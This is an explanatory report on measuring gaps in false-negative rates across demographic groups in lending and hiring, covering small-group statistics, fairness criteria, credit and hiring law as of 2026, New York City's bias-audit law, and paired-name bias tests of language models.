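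Their regression estimates a group's performance by starting with an overall value and adding adjustments for race, sex, age and the particular combination. It can also use other facts about the group, such as its average number of hospital visits. The estimate for the six Hispanic women therefore draws on data about other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The regression chooses the adjustments that minimise:

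sum over groups of (estimate − measured rate)² / sampling variance + λ × (total size of the adjustments)

Every group keeps its measured rate if λ is zero, and all groups get the same estimate if λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose the value in between that best predicts data left out of the calculation.

The 5,000 patients came from a set of 73,988 hospital admissions, so the estimates could be checked against the full set. Structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were all much more accurate than estimating each group separately, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. But they require a special bootstrap, because ordinary intervals around deliberately biased estimates are too narrow.

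The regression also helps to test whether a combination of traits has an effect beyond those of the separate traits. A model might perform badly for Black women only because it performs badly for Black people and for women, or it might have an additional problem specific to Black women. Herlihy and colleagues looked for such additional effects in five commercial speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings. They found some when they treated the recordings as independent. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and when they averaged the results for each speaker, the evidence for an additional effect disappeared, while the separate effects of race and sex remained.

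In the hospital data, they found no detectable variation in false-negative rates. The intervals were so wide that they called this result inconclusive.

### Tests that change with group size

Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a fixed limit, such as a gap of ten points, produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, of which Ferrara is the lead author, replaces the limit with one of two tests, depending on how many people were accepted and rejected inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the test uses the Wald interval. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation.

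The paper calculates how many members of a group must be rejected to establish that a classifier rejects that group more often than others. If the classifier rejects 30% of people overall, at least six members of a group of ten must be rejected. If it rejects half of all people, nine must be. If it rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. These figures are for selection rates. Testing recall requires the same numbers of qualified people, so the groups would have to be larger.

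The Bayesian calculation starts by assuming that every rate is equally likely, and this assumption affects the estimates most in the smallest groups. If a classifier rejects both members of a group of two, the Bayesian estimate of the group's rejection rate is 75%, not 100%. Choosing the test by group size does not account for the number of groups, so the auditor still needs to correct for multiple tests. The paper also warns that auditors can hide bias by reporting only the most favourable of many fairness measures, and recommends reporting every measure tested.

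### When small groups disappear from the audit

When results for small groups are unreliable, auditors often leave those groups out, as New York City's rules for hiring software allow, or merge them into a category such as "other". Both can hide serious harm. Suppose recall is 50% for a group with 20 qualified people and 90% for another with 80. Merging them gives a recall of 82%, which looks better than average if the average elsewhere is 80%. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups may further marginalise their members. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox lets the user set a minimum group size. Roy and colleagues also set a minimum but list the groups below it.

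Looking at one trait at a time can hide harm even when every group is large. Suppose recall is 70% for Black women and white men but 90% for Black men and white women, with equal numbers in each group. Recall is then 80% for women, men, Black people and white people alike.

The number of combinations of traits soon becomes too large for any dataset to cover. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before considering age. They argue that any solution should meet "minimal justice", which requires that the standard of fairness not be lower for some groups than for others.

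On this basis they criticise a rule by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population and requires the result to stay below a limit. The weighting makes the rule easier to check statistically, because the noisiest estimates count for little. However, if the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never violate it, even if the model is wrong about every member. The rule can also discourage collecting more data on a small group, because a larger share can turn a pass into a fail. With a limit of 0.05, a 70-point gap passes if the group makes up 1% of the data (0.007) and fails if it makes up 20% (0.14).

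Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a model performs well enough for every group. An "optimist" presumes that it does until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes that it does not. If the filter passes 14 of 20 qualified applicants in a group, its estimated recall for that group is 70%, plus or minus 17 points. The optimist would accept a recall as high as 87%, and the pessimist would accept no more than 53%. Each then scores the model by its lowest figure for any group.

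The optimist's approach rewards an organisation for having little data, because uncertainty raises the score. But when Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of data from 18 standard datasets, the optimist's scores generally rose, because more data improved the models. The pessimist's approach gives a clearer reason to collect data, but it uses the Wald interval, which fails in tiny groups. If a group has one member and the model classifies that member correctly, the lower limit is 100%. A Wilson interval would put it at about 27%.

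Uncertainty also matters when developers try to remove the gaps. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes models that lose accuracy by correcting differences that are only noise. It proposes counting only the "significant excess", the distance between zero and the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. An interval from −6 to 32 points includes zero, so its excess is zero, while one from 1.5 to 18 points has an excess of 1.5. If the true gaps are all zero, the average excess over many groups will still be slightly above zero, because a few intervals will exclude zero by chance. If a gap is real, the excess usually understates it, because it counts only the part beyond the margin of error.

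The paper's training method, SAFER, concentrates on statistically significant gaps. On the Adult data, SAFER and a method that penalises every gap could both halve the average excess in recall gaps, but SAFER predicted better, with a log loss of 0.383 against 0.411. On a small German credit dataset, where almost no gaps were significant, the two methods performed about equally well.

SAFER's weakness is that it does little to correct a real gap in a small group if the gap never becomes significant. In the Adult experiment, the 228 groups averaged only five high earners each in the training data.

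## Why do gaps in false-negative rates matter in lending?

A false negative in lending leaves a creditworthy applicant without the house or car, or with a more expensive loan from another lender. A refusal also denies the applicant a chance to build a repayment record, which the next lender will want to see. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of US mortgages, warn that this can become a cycle. People who have had less access to credit have thinner credit files, which makes it harder for lenders to judge them and leads to more refusals.

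A lender barely notices its false negatives. A default appears in its accounts as a loss, but the profit it missed by refusing a good applicant doesn't appear, because nobody learns that the applicant would have repaid. Even a lender that did know would worry more about defaults. If it breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of repaying, one default costs as much as 82/18, or about 4.6, repaid loans earn. It would therefore rather refuse four good applicants than make one bad loan, even though those four applicants lose loans they would have repaid.

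### Equal opportunity and what it costs the lender

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a criterion called equal opportunity, which requires equal recall across groups. This criterion sets no condition for people who would default. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal false-positive rates. A perfect classifier meets both criteria, but it fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, whenever base rates differ between groups.

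A lender can meet the criterion without retraining its model:

1. Choose a target recall, such as 80%.
2. For each group, find the cut-off that approves 80% of the people who would repay.
3. Calculate the profit from lending at those cut-offs.
4. Repeat for other targets and keep the most profitable one.

Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, from the credit bureau TransUnion. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months as defaulting. This gave them an outcome for everyone in the data, whereas a lender has none for the applicants it refuses. But the data could not cover people without a credit score.

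A score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates, corresponded to an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. Hardt and colleagues assumed that the lender broke even at that level and compared five rules:

| Rule | How the lender sets cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each race, at the score where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
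| Equal opportunity | Separately, so that recall is equal | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Separately and partly at random, so that recall and false-positive rates are equal | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Separately, so that selection rates are equal | 69.8% |

Under the race-blind rule, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. The maximum-profit rule also disadvantaged them, while demographic parity favoured them. Equal opportunity removed the gap at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalised odds cost more than equal opportunity because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults the scores predicted worst. It also made loans slightly harder to get for people of every race who would not default.

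Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a useful incentive to predict repayment better. A race-blind lender that cannot tell which members of a small group are creditworthy loses little by refusing most of them. Under equal opportunity, it has to approve the same share of good payers in that group as in any other, so poor information about the group costs the lender money. Unlike the applicants, the lender can invest in better information.

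"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" uses two cases to show why a recall gap does not prove unfairness. In the first, a score relies partly on a feature such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the second, the score relies on income, which affects repayment directly. The scores, groups and outcomes are related in exactly the same way in both cases, so the recall gaps are identical. An auditor has to know what the features mean and how they influence repayment to tell the cases apart.

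### When more lending harms the group

The main objection to equalising recall is that it can hurt the people it is meant to help. A lender usually raises a group's recall by lowering the cut-off for that group, which brings in riskier borrowers, and those who default damage their credit. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studied this with a simple model in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it and being refused leaves it unchanged.

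Suppose that repayment adds 50 points and default removes 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A group of 400 people contains 100 at each of four levels of risk, and the lender starts with the safest:

| Chance of repaying among the 100 people added | Average change in their scores | Group's recall so far | Average change across the whole group so far |
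|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +35 | 35% | +8.8 |
| 75% | +12.5 | 63% | +11.9 |
| 55% | −17.5 | 85% | +7.5 |
| 40% | −40 | 100% | −2.5 |

A lender that needs an 82% chance of repayment would stop after the first row. If it had to match another group's recall of 63%, this group would gain. At 85%, the group's average score would still rise, but by less than if the lender had maximised its profit. At 100%, the group would be worse off than if nobody had lent to it.

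Liu and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Lending for maximum profit never lowers a group's average score if the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. This condition is plausible because a default can cost the lender the whole loan, while repayment earns only the interest. Equal opportunity improves on maximum profit when it increases lending moderately. It is more likely to increase lending too much when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender then chooses the shared recall mostly to suit the larger group.

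Equal opportunity, which requires equal recall across groups, can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group. Suppose 30 members of a group of 100 have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance. If the lender approves only those 30, it approves 89% of the group's expected good payers, so recall is 89%. If recall is 75% in another group with a higher approval rate, the lender could equalise recall by refusing some of the 30.

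The objection is weaker if the lender underestimates how likely the group is to repay. The lender then starts out making too few loans, so extra lending has more room to help.

The model also leaves out the harm that refusals do to applicants, which equal opportunity is meant to prevent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain how to add it. If a refusal did as much damage as losing 20 points, even people with a 55% chance of repaying would be better off with a loan. The model therefore shows that equal recall does not guarantee a benefit, but whether equal recall does harm in a particular market depends on how much refusals and defaults hurt people there.

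### Noisy credit scores

A lender can raise recall by lowering the cut-off, but better information could also let it approve more good payers without approving more bad ones. Suppose that groups A and B each contain 50 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and 50 with a 50% chance, and the lender requires at least an 80% chance. Credit files in group A are detailed enough to tell the two kinds of applicant apart, while those in group B contain so little that everyone scores 70%.

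| | Approved | Repay | Default | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 64% |
| Group B, thin files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Group B, thin files, approving enough people at random to match group A's recall | 64 | 45 | 19 | 64% |
| Group B, files as informative as group A's | 50 | 45 | 5 | 64% |

Lending at random and improving the files both produce 45 repaid loans, but lending at random causes nearly four times as many defaults.

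Blattner and Nelson looked for this problem in the US mortgage market. They combined TransUnion's credit records on 50 million people with property and marketing data, and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. To judge the risk of rejected applicants, they checked whether those people fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This is a rough substitute for a mortgage default, because only 35% of approved applicants who fell that far behind on their mortgage also did so on one of these other debts.

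VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted these defaults less well for disadvantaged applicants. Its AUC was 0.81 for minority applicants and 0.86 for others. The AUC was 0.79 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes and 0.87 for the rest.

Better modelling did not close the gap. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. With one machine-learning method, the AUC gap between minority and other applicants was 0.047 for a shared model, 0.048 for separate models and 0.046 for a model trained with equal weight on both groups.

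The contents of the credit files mattered more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in the length of people's records, their past defaults and the kinds of loan they held accounted for about half the gap in AUC. Most of the rest was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict for disadvantaged groups. Adding records of payday loans did not help.

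They then estimated how lenders combine credit scores with other information and what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone. In the table, a "good risk" is an applicant whose true chance of repaying is above the lender's cut-off.

| | Approved | Good risks among those refused | Bad risks among those approved | Implied false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-minority applicants | 54.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3% |
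| Minority applicants | 37.4% | 9.7% | 14.1% | 16% |
| Minority applicants, equally precise scores | 45.4% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 7% |
| Higher-income applicants | 53.5% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3% |
| Low-income applicants | 35.7% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 11% |
| Low-income applicants, equally precise scores | 36.5% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 14% |

The last column follows from the other three. Lenders refused 62.6% of minority applicants, and 9.7% of those refused were good risks, which is 6.1% of all minority applicants. Lenders approved another 32.1% of all minority applicants who were good risks, so they wrongly refused 6.1 of every 38.2 good risks, or 16%.

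For minority applicants, more precise scores would reduce both wrongful refusals and bad loans, which a lower cut-off cannot do. They would also nearly halve the gap in approval rates, from 17.1 points to 9.1. For low-income applicants, the approval gap would shrink by less than a point and the false-negative rate would rise, although Blattner and Nelson's summary implies similar benefits for both groups. Part of the rise in the false-negative rate may come from a change in who counts as a good risk, since lenders in the simulation also reset their cut-offs to break even.

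The gap in false-negative rates does not seem to come from banks holding minority applicants to a stricter standard. If banks had been stricter, minority borrowers who barely qualified for a loan should have defaulted less often than other borrowers who barely qualified. Blattner and Nelson estimated default rates of 6.9% for these minority borrowers and 6.3% for the others, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modestly stricter standard.

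These results partly support Hardt and colleagues' point about incentives. In a simulation where lenders saw only credit scores, the share of refused applicants who were good risks rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants. Lenders who look beyond the score therefore already avoid some wrongful refusals. The support is only partial because no single lender can give an applicant ten years of credit history.

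### What refusal rates reveal

Many studies of mortgage discrimination compare refusal rates because this does not require knowing who would have repaid. In 2021, Martinez and Kirchner of the news organisation The Markup analysed public records of US mortgage applications from 2019. According to *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), they found substantial racial gaps in approvals even after accounting for applicants' finances, including their debt-to-income ratios. However, the public records leave out credit scores, which may have differed greatly between applicants with the same income and debts. The remaining gap could therefore reflect differences in risk, discrimination or both.

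*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data that included credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, software that assesses applications without using race. Minority applicants tended to have lower scores and to be borrowing more relative to what they owned, and the software was less likely to recommend approving them. The recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gaps in refusals, leaving one to two percentage points unexplained. Other risk factors missing from the data accounted for at least part of the rest.

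This is good evidence that most of the gap in refusals does not come from loan officers treating similar applicants differently. It does not show that false-negative rates are equal, because the study takes the risk factors as given. If thin credit files give many creditworthy minority applicants low scores, a lender that refuses everyone with a low score applies the same rule to all races but still refuses creditworthy minority applicants at a higher rate. Bhutta and colleagues put noise in credit files outside the scope of their study. A remaining refusal gap of one or two percentage points is therefore compatible with Blattner and Nelson's much larger gap in wrongful refusals.

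Whether the mortgage market as a whole appears fair can depend on the measure used. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, applied six common definitions of fairness and reached markedly different conclusions.

### Machine-learning and language-model underwriting

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online lender's newer underwriting model and found racial and gender disparities that differences in risk did not explain. The audit covered loan pricing but not approvals, so it is evidence about who pays more for credit and does not measure false-negative rates. The auditors had to infer borrowers' race and gender, which may have made the disparities look smaller than they were. Giving the model each applicant's race and gender could have reduced the disparities, but US law forbids lenders from doing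 that.

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can submit the same application twice and change only the applicant's race. Bowen, Price and colleagues did this by adding a race and a credit score to real mortgage applications. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants, and charging them higher interest. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reproduces their summary. The disparities appeared in several generations of models from three companies, and were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

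*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests language models on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differ only in whether the applicant's name is typically Black or typically white. This design cannot measure recall, since nobody knows which applicants would have repaid. It can show whether race itself changed a recommendation, which a performance gap alone cannot. Because an instruction that corrects a model's decisions may leave the cause of the bias in place, the paper also examines the mechanisms inside the models.

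### US credit law in December 2026

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected category. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff usually has to show first that a practice causes a disparity. The lender then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that need.

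Lending discrimination cases usually start from approval rates, but a gap in recall can matter at the second step, when the lender defends those rates. If the lender argues that its model predicts repayment, that defence is less convincing when the model rejects a larger share of good payers in the group with the low approval rate than in other groups. But the lender cannot simply adopt Hardt and colleagues' solution of a separate cut-off for each race, because that is disparate treatment.

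The federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so agencies had to act through their own regulations and enforcement.

The main statute in credit is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements through Regulation B. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule, effective July 21, stating that the act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the agency received about 64,500 comments and said that most opposed the change.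 The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which for-profit lenders could offer loans designed for disadvantaged groups.

The CFPB had changed its enforcement before the rule took effect. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders or enforcing fair-lending law, and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A gap in false-negative rates is not direct evidence of intent, because noisy data can produce a gap even when no one means to discriminate.

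On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations sued the CFPB in federal court to challenge the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

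Lenders can still face disparate impact claims under other laws. In 2015, the Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advised lenders in 2026 not to abandon disparate impact analysis, because liability remained under that act and many state laws. Someone refused a mortgage therefore has stronger protection than someone refused a car loan or credit card, who may have to rely on state law.

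New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, asked a federal court to strike it down. As Romero (2026) explains in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law prohibits. This is a difficulty for a lender that wants to equalise recall by using separate cut-offs for each group, but much less so for one that collects better evidence of repayment, such as rent records, and applies the same cut-off to everyone.

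## What do false-negative gaps mean in hiring, and can they be measured?

An employer that attracts more good applicants still has the same number of jobs, so it has to turn some of them away, whereas a lender can usually make more loans when more creditworthy people apply. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job that 120 of them could do well, and the employer has time for 50 interviews. Even a perfect CV filter would refuse 70 of the 120, a false-negative rate of 58%.

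With K interviews and Q qualified applicants, where Q is larger than K:

recall = precision × K / Q

If 10 of the 50 interviews go to people who couldn't do the job, precision is 80%. The other 40 go to qualified applicants, of whom there are 120, so recall is 33% and the false-negative rate is 67%. Even a perfect filter would have a false-negative rate of 58%, because there are only 50 interviews, so the filter's mistakes add only about eight points. A rate that would be alarming at a bank may therefore mean only that a job had many more qualified applicants than interviews.

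A gap between groups still matters, because it shows how the employer divides rejections of qualified applicants between them. Suppose 100 of the 120 qualified applicants belong to group A and 20 to group B, and the filter picks 45 from group A and 5 from group B for interviews. The false-negative rates are 55% and 75%, even though precision is 100% in both groups. Giving three of group A's interviews to qualified members of group B would change the rates to 58% and 60%. If the number of interviews is fixed and they all go to qualified people, the employer can lower one group's rate only by raising the other's.

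Chance could also explain a gap like this. If the employer had drawn 50 names at random from the 120 qualified applicants, group B would have received five interviews or fewer about 8% of the time.

When an employer has very few interviews to offer, the gap in false-negative rates can look deceptively small in percentage points. If the employer had only six interviews and gave them all to group A, the false-negative rates would be 94% for group A and 100% for group B, a gap of six points, even though nobody in group B got an interview. Dividing one group's recall by the other's avoids this problem. In the example with 50 interviews, qualified members of group A were 1.8 times as likely to get an interview (45% against 25%).

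### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Hiring audits usually report selection rates instead of false-negative rates. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many US workplace discrimination laws, calls the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is not the legal standard for discrimination.

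The impact ratio counts every applicant, qualified or not, so it can disagree with the false-negative rate in either direction. Here are the results of two filters, each used on 200 applicants from each group:

| | First filter, group A | First filter, group B | Second filter, group A | Second filter, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| Qualified applicants passed | 40 | 20 | 80 | 32 |
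| Other applicants passed | 10 | 30 | 10 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 25% | 25% | 45% | 24% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The first filter has a perfect impact ratio but rejects qualified applicants three times as often in group B. The ratio doesn't show this gap because the filter also passes too many unqualified applicants from that group. The second filter falls far short of the four-fifths rule, yet it rejects qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups.

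The measures fit together as follows, with each ratio comparing group B with group A:

impact ratio = (ratio of base rates) × (ratio of recalls) / (ratio of precisions)

For the second filter, this is 0.4 × 1 / 0.75, or 0.53. A low impact ratio may therefore come from unequal base rates, unequal recall or both, and the ratio alone does not show which.

The selection-rate ratio has the advantage that an auditor needs to know only who applied, which group they belong to and whom the tool selected. A low ratio can also help start a disparate impact claim, though Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against disparate impact.

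### Why employers rarely know their false-negative rates

Employers, like lenders, have selective labels, but usually fewer of them. A lender finds out whether every borrower repays. An employer that interviews the 50 people its filter selects and hires five of them finds out only how those five perform, so it can't even be sure of the filter's precision.

Interviewing some refused applicants at random would help measure the gap, but few of them are qualified. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the filter refused 950 people, and only 15 of them were qualified members of group B. An employer that interviewed 100 of the 950, chosen at random, would expect to meet one or two of those 15. It would also rely on interviewers to recognise them as qualified.

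Performance records can be biased too, because supervisors usually write them. If supervisors underrate good workers in group B, a model that predicts the ratings can look accurate while missing those workers, just as the health-care algorithm looked accurate when judged by costs.

### The employment-testing debate

Psychologists were already arguing about these measures in the 1960s and 1970s, when the question was whether written tests were fair to Black applicants. They proposed several rival criteria, including these three:

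- **Cleary (1968), in *Test Bias*:** a test is biased against a group if the performance predicted from a shared formula is consistently too low for its members.
- **Thorndike (1971), in *Concepts of Culture-Fairness*:** each group should receive places in proportion to the number of its members who would succeed.
- **Cole (1973), in *Bias in Selection*:** people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, which means equal recall.

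Cleary compared admission test scores with grades at three racially integrated colleges. At two of them, she found no significant difference between Black and white students in how scores related to grades. At the third, the formula used for both groups predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. By her definition, the test was not biased against them.

A test can pass Cleary's criterion and fail the other two. Suppose test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve in each group, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Group B's average score is one standard deviation below group A's, and its average performance is half a standard deviation below, exactly as the scores predict. The employer selects everyone who scores above group A's average, and doing the job well means performing above group A's average.

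| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 50% | 31% |
| Selected | 50% | 16% |
| People selected for each person who would do well | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 67% | 32% |
| Precision | 67% | 61% |

The test is unbiased by Cleary's criterion, because people with the same score perform equally well on average, whatever their group. By Thorndike's criterion, group B receives only about half the places it should. The test is also unfair by Cole's criterion, because the employer rejects a third of the good workers in group A and about two-thirds of those in group B. The groups differ more in their scores than in their performance, so a single cut-off excludes a larger share of group B's good workers.

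The employer would have to lower group B's cut-off by about 0.8 standard deviations to equalise recall. It would then select 43% of group B, but only 48% of those selected would do the job well, compared with 67% of those selected from group A. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests for different races or sexes. A more accurate test could narrow the recall gap without separate cut-offs.

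Petersen and Novick (1976) objected in *An Evaluation of Some Models for Culture-Fair Selection* that criteria like Cole's cover only people who would succeed. If those people deserve an equal chance of selection, people who would fail seem to deserve an equal chance of rejection, but the two rules usually call for different cut-offs. They preferred that employers state how much each kind of mistake matters. Professional standards for employment tests later relied mainly on Cleary's approach, which may be one reason employers seldom look at recall.

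### New York City's bias audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

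The auditor must calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio. It doesn't require the auditor to determine which applicants were qualified, so an audit can comply without any information about false negatives. It also doesn't require these calculations for age or disability.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can miss differences elsewhere in the distribution. Those differences matter most when the employer can select few applicants. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply and half of each group scores above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the 20 highest scorers all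 belong to group A and the employer interviews only them, nobody from group B gets an interview.

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still report its size and selection rate. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women (41%) and 52% of white men, the most selected group. The women's impact ratio of 0.79 is the only one below 0.8 in the example, but the auditor could leave it out because they are only 17 of the 2,571 applicants.

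Caution about such a small group makes statistical sense, since selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But the rule is based on a group's share of the data, although its size is what matters. In another of the city's examples, a category of four people is large enough to require a ratio because the audit covers only 168 applicants. In an audit of 100,000 people, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900.

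Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software.

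A missing audit may be legal, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that, under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if its output is the only factor, the most important one, or able to override the others. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the test, so an outsider can't tell whether a company without an audit is breaking the law or has concluded that it is exempt.

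The published results are also hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. *Null Compliance* had earlier examined 386 ratios from 13 reports and found that 96% were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because each report has about 30 ratios, so even if only a small share are low, many reports will contain at least one.

Results are also uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked information about race or sex for some applicants. In the city's first worked example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84, but the sex or race of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the ratio would be 0.51. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic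 assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits contained little evidence about real hiring. An employer may rely on data pooled from several companies, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it was the employer's own. Auditors may use test data when real data are too scarce, and one audit assigned its imaginary applicants random scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. If recruiters overrule the tool, the two kinds of audit could have very different results.

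In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

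Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. Stricter enforcement would produce more impact ratios, but the law would still not require anyone to estimate recall.

### Changing only the name

The paired tests that researchers have used on mortgage applications also work for hiring. Only the name on the résumé changes, so nobody has to know who is qualified. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised version of this test with about 361,000 invented résumés and five language models. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications but gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about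 one to three percentage points.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 language models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Swapping the names between the CVs ensured that neither sex had better qualifications. The models chose the woman about 57% of the time. They also tended to prefer whichever CV came first, so a model can reject good applicants for reasons unrelated to any protected category.

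The results of a bias test can depend on how realistic the test is. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests. When they added details about a real company and told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A test with no limit on places may therefore miss bias that appears when an employer has to be selective.

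Paired tests and error rates can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a filter rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year, which excludes 10 of 100 qualified men and 30 of 100 qualified women. Changing the name on an application would not change the result, so a paired test would show no difference, but the false-negative rate is 20 percentage points higher for women.

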